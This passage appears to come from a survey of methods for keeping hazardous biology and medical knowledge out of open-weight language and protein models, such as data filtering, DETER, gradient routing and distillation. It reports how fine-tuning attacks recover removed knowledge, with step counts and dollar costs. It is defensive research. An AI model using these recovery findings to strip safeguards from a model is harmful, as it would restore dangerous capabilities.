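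In the study, OpenAI assumed that somebody would remove the safeguards and measured how dangerous the model would then be, rather than how long the safeguards would last. This avoids most of the problems with claims of tamper resistance, because nobody has to guess which attack will come first. But it has a similar weakness, since an attacker with better data or methods might make the model more dangerous than OpenAI did.

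The answer also depends on how capable models are at the time. The gpt-oss models passed in 2025 partly because they were weaker than o3. If a much stronger model failed the same test, none of the safeguards in these comparisons would justify releasing it. Its developer would have to keep the weights private or find a way to build the model without the dangerous ability.

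## Removing the capability through pretraining or distillation

The safeguards described so far start from a model already trained on the dangerous material. A developer could instead keep that knowledge out of the weights from the start, so that an attacker has nothing to uncover. However, the developer then has to choose what to leave out before pretraining, the most expensive stage of training.

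### Filtering whole documents

The simplest way to keep a capability out of a model is to delete documents about the subject from its pretraining text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some with and some without documents related to the biology that WMDP-Bio covers.

Their filter keeps any document that contains fewer than two of 6,178 technical terms. A small classifier then determines which of the rest to delete. Building and running this filter took less than 1% of the compute used for training. A stricter version skips the classifier and deletes everything the word list catches, about 8% of the pretraining documents. On labeled test documents, the list caught 98% of the relevant ones, but more than half of what it caught was harmless.

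The strict filter lowered the model's WMDP-Bio score from 52.8% to 39.9%. That is still well above the 25% expected from guessing, partly because some questions can be answered without knowing the subject. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and three other models all chose the right answer to 405 of the 1,273 questions without seeing the question text. On the other 868 questions, filtering lowered the score from 43.2% to 34.7%. In a harder format, where the model judges each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. Their scores on tests of general ability hardly changed.

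O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of research papers about the filtered subject, for about 10,000 steps. They report that the filtered models resisted this fine-tuning throughout, lasting more than ten times as long as the best safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breakers but didn't raise the filtered models' scores. These results are good evidence that the knowledge was missing from the filtered models and not just suppressed.

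Companies filter their data too, though they publish few details. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. They report that this cut accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to the random-guessing baseline, without reducing useful abilities.

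### Filtering individual tokens

Deleting whole documents is imprecise, because a harmless document can contain a few dangerous sentences and a dangerous one can contain a lot of useful text. Models can also learn from small fragments. GPT-2 learned some French from phrases quoted in English documents, even though its developers had tried to train it only on English.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes a way to filter individual tokens from pretraining data instead of whole documents. A classifier labels every token in the text. The labeled tokens are then either kept as context that the model isn't trained to predict, or replaced with a placeholder so that the model never sees them. Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. Models this small have no dangerous abilities to measure, so they tried to remove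 medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens damaged biology knowledge less than filtering documents did.

The largest filtered models did little better than guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, and their answers to common health questions were ten times less correct. Rathi and Radford also express the effect as a compute slowdown, estimating how many times more compute a filtered model used than an unfiltered model would need to reach the same error on medical text. For the largest models, the slowdown was over 7,000 times with token filtering and about 30 times with document filtering.

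These ratios are easier to picture as model sizes. When the amount of training text grows in proportion to the number of weights $N$, as is usual in such experiments, computing grows with $N^2$. A slowdown of 7,000 is then equivalent to shrinking the model by a factor of

$$\sqrt{7{,}000} \approx 84.$$

On medical text, the filtered model with 1.8 billion weights would do about as well as an unfiltered one with 21 million. With document filtering, it would match an unfiltered model with about 330 million. The largest model in the study used only roughly 100 times as much computing as the smallest, so the figure of 7,000 seems to come from extending a trend line well below the smallest model.

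The slowdown is also weak evidence about fine-tuning, because it comes from comparing models trained from scratch. An attacker starts with a model already trained on English, statistics and cell biology. In their fine-tuning tests, Rathi and Radford found filtering ten times as robust as a leading unlearning method, which is a large improvement but far smaller than the 7,000-fold slowdown.

### DETER

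Filtering leaves the developer with a pile of deleted documents. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, published in November, use them to train the model away from the subject while pretraining is still under way. They too chose medicine as the subject. They ranked documents by medical content and removed the top ones until 20% of the tokens were gone. Ordinary training on the remaining text then alternates with occasional suppression steps on the most medical of the removed documents. Leaving out the details of the optimizer, the two kinds of step are

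$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla \ell(\theta;\, \text{kept text}), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla \ell(\theta;\, \text{removed text}),$$

where $\ell$ is the prediction error and $\eta$ the learning rate. The plus sign means that the second step makes the model worse at predicting medical text. It comes once every 50 steps, with $c$ set to 5 for most models and 3 for the largest, and it adds about 2% to the computing.

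Glarou and Jaggi then fine-tuned each model on medical papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. They counted the tokens it took for the model to predict other PubMed text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. These are the results in millions of tokens, averaged over three runs with the best learning rate for the attacker:

| Weights in the model | Filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | DETER |
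|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, the attack needed 20 times as many tokens against DETER as against filtering alone, and nearly 14 times as many as against filtering followed by RMU. DETER's advantage grew with model size. The absolute amounts are still tiny. Each step of the attack used 40,960 tokens, so filtering alone lasted two or three steps and DETER lasted about 51. Those 51 steps used 2.09 million tokens, which is 0.01% of the number used in pretraining.

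The timing of suppression matters more than the loss function. When Glarou and Jaggi applied the same kind of suppression to the same documents after pretraining, the 521-million-weight model resisted fine-tuning for about 1.05 times as long as with filtering alone, compared with 13.5 times for DETER. They suggest that DETER's suppression steps weaken medical predictions while the ordinary training steps in between maintain the model's other abilities. Of the seven suppression losses they tried, this simple one gave the best balance between resistance and general ability. The others mostly specify what the model should predict in place of medical text.

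O'Brien and colleagues had less success with a method that also specified what the model should learn instead. They added documents full of false biology to the last stage of pretraining, but the model often did better on the real test, perhaps because it still learned the subject's vocabulary and style from the false documents.

DETER raised the largest model's error on general text by only 0.01 over the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.06 for RMU. The error on biology questions rose more, by 0.59, compared with 0.44 for filtering alone and 1.13 for RMU. Starting suppression after 60% of pretraining made the 521-million-weight model more resistant, and it held out 16 times as long as with filtering alone, but this harmed its performance on biology more.

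Before the attack, filtering had raised the largest model's error on PubMed text by 0.21, which makes each token about 1.2 times less probable on average. DETER had raised it by 8.04, which makes each token about 3,100 times less probable. A model that had merely read little medicine would predict medical text far better than that, so DETER must be actively suppressing the ability, and some of the 2.09 million tokens must go toward undoing that suppression.

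A high starting error doesn't by itself make a model resistant, though. RMU raised the error by 4.05, but it still came down after 0.15 million tokens. Glarou and Jaggi saw something similar when they changed DETER's optimizer, which keeps separate running records of past gradients for ordinary and suppression steps. Using one record for both made medical error much higher at the end of pretraining, but nearly all of the extra error vanished in the first few steps of the attack. It is still unknown why DETER's suppression lasts longer.

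### Predicting medical text without knowing medicine

A model can learn to predict medical papers without learning much medicine, since much of the text is predictable from its style and vocabulary. Glarou and Jaggi checked this by measuring the error on medical questions before the attack and again when the model first matched the unfiltered one on PubMed text. These are the results for the 521-million-weight models, where zero would mean the same error as the unfiltered model:

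| Method | Before the attack | When PubMed text matches |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 1.37 | 1.54 |
| Filtering, then RMU | 5.35 | 1.63 |
| Token filtering | 2.64 | 2.34 |
| DETER | 5.33 | 2.32 |

With filtering alone, the model caught up on PubMed text after training on 0.12 million tokens but became slightly worse at answering medical questions. It caught up quickly because it was never far behind on medical prose and needed only a few steps to adapt to the style of the papers. The fast recovery is therefore not evidence that medical knowledge comes back after a few steps.

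RMU looks worse by this measure. Most of the extra error it had added beyond filtering disappeared, as one would expect if RMU had only suppressed knowledge the model still had. DETER ended level with token filtering, although it took nearly nine times as many tokens to get there. In longer attacks, of 8 million tokens on the 521-million-weight model and 16 million on the largest, DETER stayed ahead of filtering alone on medical questions, but token filtering had caught up by the end. Combining DETER with token filtering might work better than either, but Glarou and Jaggi leave that to later work. They pretrained each model only once, so some of the differences between sizes may be due to chance.

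### Filtered protein models

Protein language models could also help someone misuse biology. They learn patterns in proteins much as other language models learn patterns in text, and scientists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Their developers usually release the weights, and some leave viral data out of the training set as a safeguard.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues trained protein language models with up to 3 billion weights, some on data that included viral proteins and some on data that excluded them. Filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins and hardly affected their performance on other tasks. The effect grew with model size, mainly because the unfiltered models improved faster on viral proteins as they got larger.

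Fine-tuning on the removed data restored nearly all of the lost performance, and the computing cost at most about $80, for the largest model. It also made the model slightly worse at other proteins, though this loss was small compared with the gain. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering can selectively weaken a protein model but isn't a robust safeguard by itself, and that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data.

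They found that recovery took more computing in larger models, and suggest that the amount needed could become a substantial obstacle to recovery in much larger ones. Part of the increase arises because larger models need more computing per token. Between the two largest models, computing per token rose about fourfold and the total computing for recovery rose three- to sixfold, so the larger model may have needed hardly any more data. From the smaller sizes to the second largest, the amount of data needed did clearly increase.

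Scale AI, working with several universities and safety organizations, found that harmful knowledge may persist in the hidden layers of a biological model whose training data was filtered, and that common techniques can recover it. An attacker may therefore not need to reteach the model everything.

### Three recovery costs for filtering

Published figures for the number of fine-tuning steps needed to undo document filtering range from two or three to more than 10,000. Rosati and colleagues found a figure in between in their comparison of unlearning methods, described earlier. They used a filtered model that O'Brien and colleagues had released, so at least two of the three figures are for the same model.

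| | O'Brien and colleagues | Rosati and colleagues | Glarou and Jaggi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the model | 6.9 billion | 6.9 billion | 1 billion |
| Filtered subject | Hazardous biology (proxy) | Hazardous biology (proxy) | Medicine |
| Attack data | Research papers | Questions from WMDP-Bio | Medical papers |
| Measure of success | Score on harder versions of WMDP-Bio | Over 60% on held-out WMDP-Bio questions | Same error on PubMed text as the unfiltered model |
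| Result for filtering | Resistance reported for a run of 10,000 steps | 126 steps at the highest learning rate | 2 to 3 steps |

O'Brien and colleagues ran an attack of 10,000 steps and present that as the most training their models withstood. Maiwald and colleagues instead cite it as the amount of training needed to restore the lost performance.

Rosati and colleagues set a higher target in one respect. The unfiltered model scored only 52.8% on WMDP-Bio, so passing 60% takes more than restoring what filtering removed. But their attack data made the target much easier to reach. They trained on 1,020 of the test's own questions and held back another 255. At 6 questions per step, 126 steps cover only 756 questions, less than one pass through the training set. A few hundred questions can't contain much of the biology needed to answer the others, but a model can learn from them how the test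 works, including that the longest answer is often right.

O'Brien and colleagues suspected the same thing in one of their own attacks, which disturbed the model's hidden states. The attack raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores but failed when the models had to judge each answer separately. The 126 steps probably reflect both learned biology and learned test-taking, and the harder versions of the test would help separate the two. The learning rate also mattered. At a third of the highest rate, the filtered model had reached only 47.6% after 510 steps.

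O'Brien and colleagues' figure differs from Glarou and Jaggi's mostly because they measured different things. Hazardous biology consists of specific facts that appear in few documents. Medicine overlaps with biology, chemistry and everyday writing, so a lot of material that helps with medical text remains after filtering. A model can also match another model's error on medical text while still lacking many facts.

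The results of O'Brien and colleagues are the most relevant to cases where someone wants a model to supply dangerous facts. They are also the most favorable to filtering, and they come from the researchers who built the filter. Their model was weak for its size even without filtering, and no comparable test exists for the much larger open-weight models of late 2026.

Computing would not be an obstacle even at 305 million tokens, since Maiwald and colleagues estimate that such a fine-tuning run costs about $50. Finding suitable data may be harder. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and they suspect that genuinely hazardous data would be even harder to assemble. This is barely an obstacle for proteins, since most of the relevant data is public. The protection that filtering provides therefore depends largely on how hard the deleted material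 is to find.

### Confining a subject to removable weights

Filtering is only as good as the labels used to choose what to delete. A model may learn a subject from the few documents the filter misses, and a filter strict enough to miss almost none deletes a lot of useful text. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, tolerates more labeling errors. The developer sets aside some of the weights for the dangerous subject, lets labeled text train only those weights, and deletes them before release.

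Suppose a model's prediction is $a + b$, the correct value is 1, and both weights start at zero. The developer reserves $b$ for the dangerous subject, and a classifier catches nine of every ten documents on that subject. If the developer filters out the documents the classifier catches, the missed ones still train $a$, and after enough of them $a$ reaches 1, so the model learns the subject despite the filter.

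With routing, the nine labeled documents train only $b$, and the tenth trains both weights. In each round, $b$ gets ten updates and $a$ gets one, so $b$ grows ten times as fast. The weights stop changing when $a + b = 1$, with $b$ at about 0.91 and $a$ at about 0.09. Deleting $b$ leaves a prediction of 0.09. The unlabeled documents add little to $a$ because the updates to $b$ remove most of the error.

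Real networks don't divide so neatly, and deleting weights can damage other capabilities that depend on them. Shilov and colleagues developed a later version in 2025, called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). Glarou and Jaggi say it resists fine-tuning and can do better than filtering when labels are imperfect, but they didn't compare it with DETER.

Maiwald and colleagues point out that the approach also yields two models from one training run. A company could give trusted users, such as vaccine researchers, the complete model and release only the version with the weights removed. Roland and colleagues studied this kind of access control in July 2026 in models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the results of that study followed the same trend as data filtering, with larger models losing more of the unwanted ability.

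### Distilling an unlearned model

A developer with a finished model can no longer filter its training data, but can use the model to train another one. In distillation, a new model (the student) learns to imitate the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). In 2025, Lee, Foote and colleagues applied distillation to unlearning by first making the teacher unlearn a subject with an ordinary unlearning method, then training a student on its outputs.

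Ordinary unlearning changes a model's outputs much more than its knowledge, but this weakness does no harm in distillation because a student that starts from random weights learns only from the teacher's outputs. Suppose a teacher still has a dangerous fact in its weights but gives every possible answer the same probability. Fine-tuning the teacher may quickly bring the fact back. A student trained on those equal probabilities gets no information about the correct answer, so it has no hidden knowledge for later fine-tuning to recover.

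If the teacher's unlearning is incomplete, the student may still acquire some of the knowledge. It can learn from teacher outputs that make the right answer even slightly more likely, and distillation repeats this signal over a lot of text.

The other problem is that training a student from random weights takes far more computing than any edit to a finished model. A developer could reduce the computing by starting from a partly scrambled copy of the teacher's weights. Preserving more of the original weights means the student needs less training, but it may also inherit more hidden knowledge. The most robust option is therefore the one closest to repeating pretraining.

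Rathi and Radford write that a student trained this way can match a model that saw only harmless data. However, O'Brien and colleagues note that the experiments covered only models with up to 500 million weights and attacks of up to 500 steps. Distillation may suit large companies best, since many already distill big models into smaller ones and could add an unlearning step first.

### What a filtered model can still do

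Like unlearning, filtering can't stop a model from using dangerous information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues asked 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breakers largely prevented this, and filtering and circuit breakers together also withstood some other attacks better than either did alone. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

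How much this matters depends on the material. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little if it repeats what a search has found, because the user could have read it directly. A capable model might still help by explaining a difficult paper or combining several. The same property can be useful to a company that keeps its weights private, because the company could connect a filtered model to a restricted library and give only trusted users access.

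Filtering doesn't teach a model to refuse, either, so a filtered model may try to answer a dangerous question and get it wrong. Developers can add refusal training afterwards. Rathi and Radford found that their token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered ones did, although one might expect refusal training to work badly on a subject that the model barely recognizes. Fine-tuning could presumably remove these refusals as easily as any others, but the model would have less dangerous information to provide.

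Filtering has worked less well for toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues tested two models from another group, each with 1.7 billion weights, one of which was trained on data without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning, and it was much easier to mislead with a prompt full of bad examples. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply with harmful requests. A model can pick those up from almost any text, or from a short prompt.

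Many dangerous abilities may fall between these two cases. Hacking, for example, depends partly on knowledge of particular flaws, which a filter could remove, and partly on programming skill that a useful model needs. Removing everything that contributes to hacking would ruin the model for ordinary software work. Filtering was easier in the biology and medicine experiments because those subjects have distinctive vocabularies and large collections of labeled papers.
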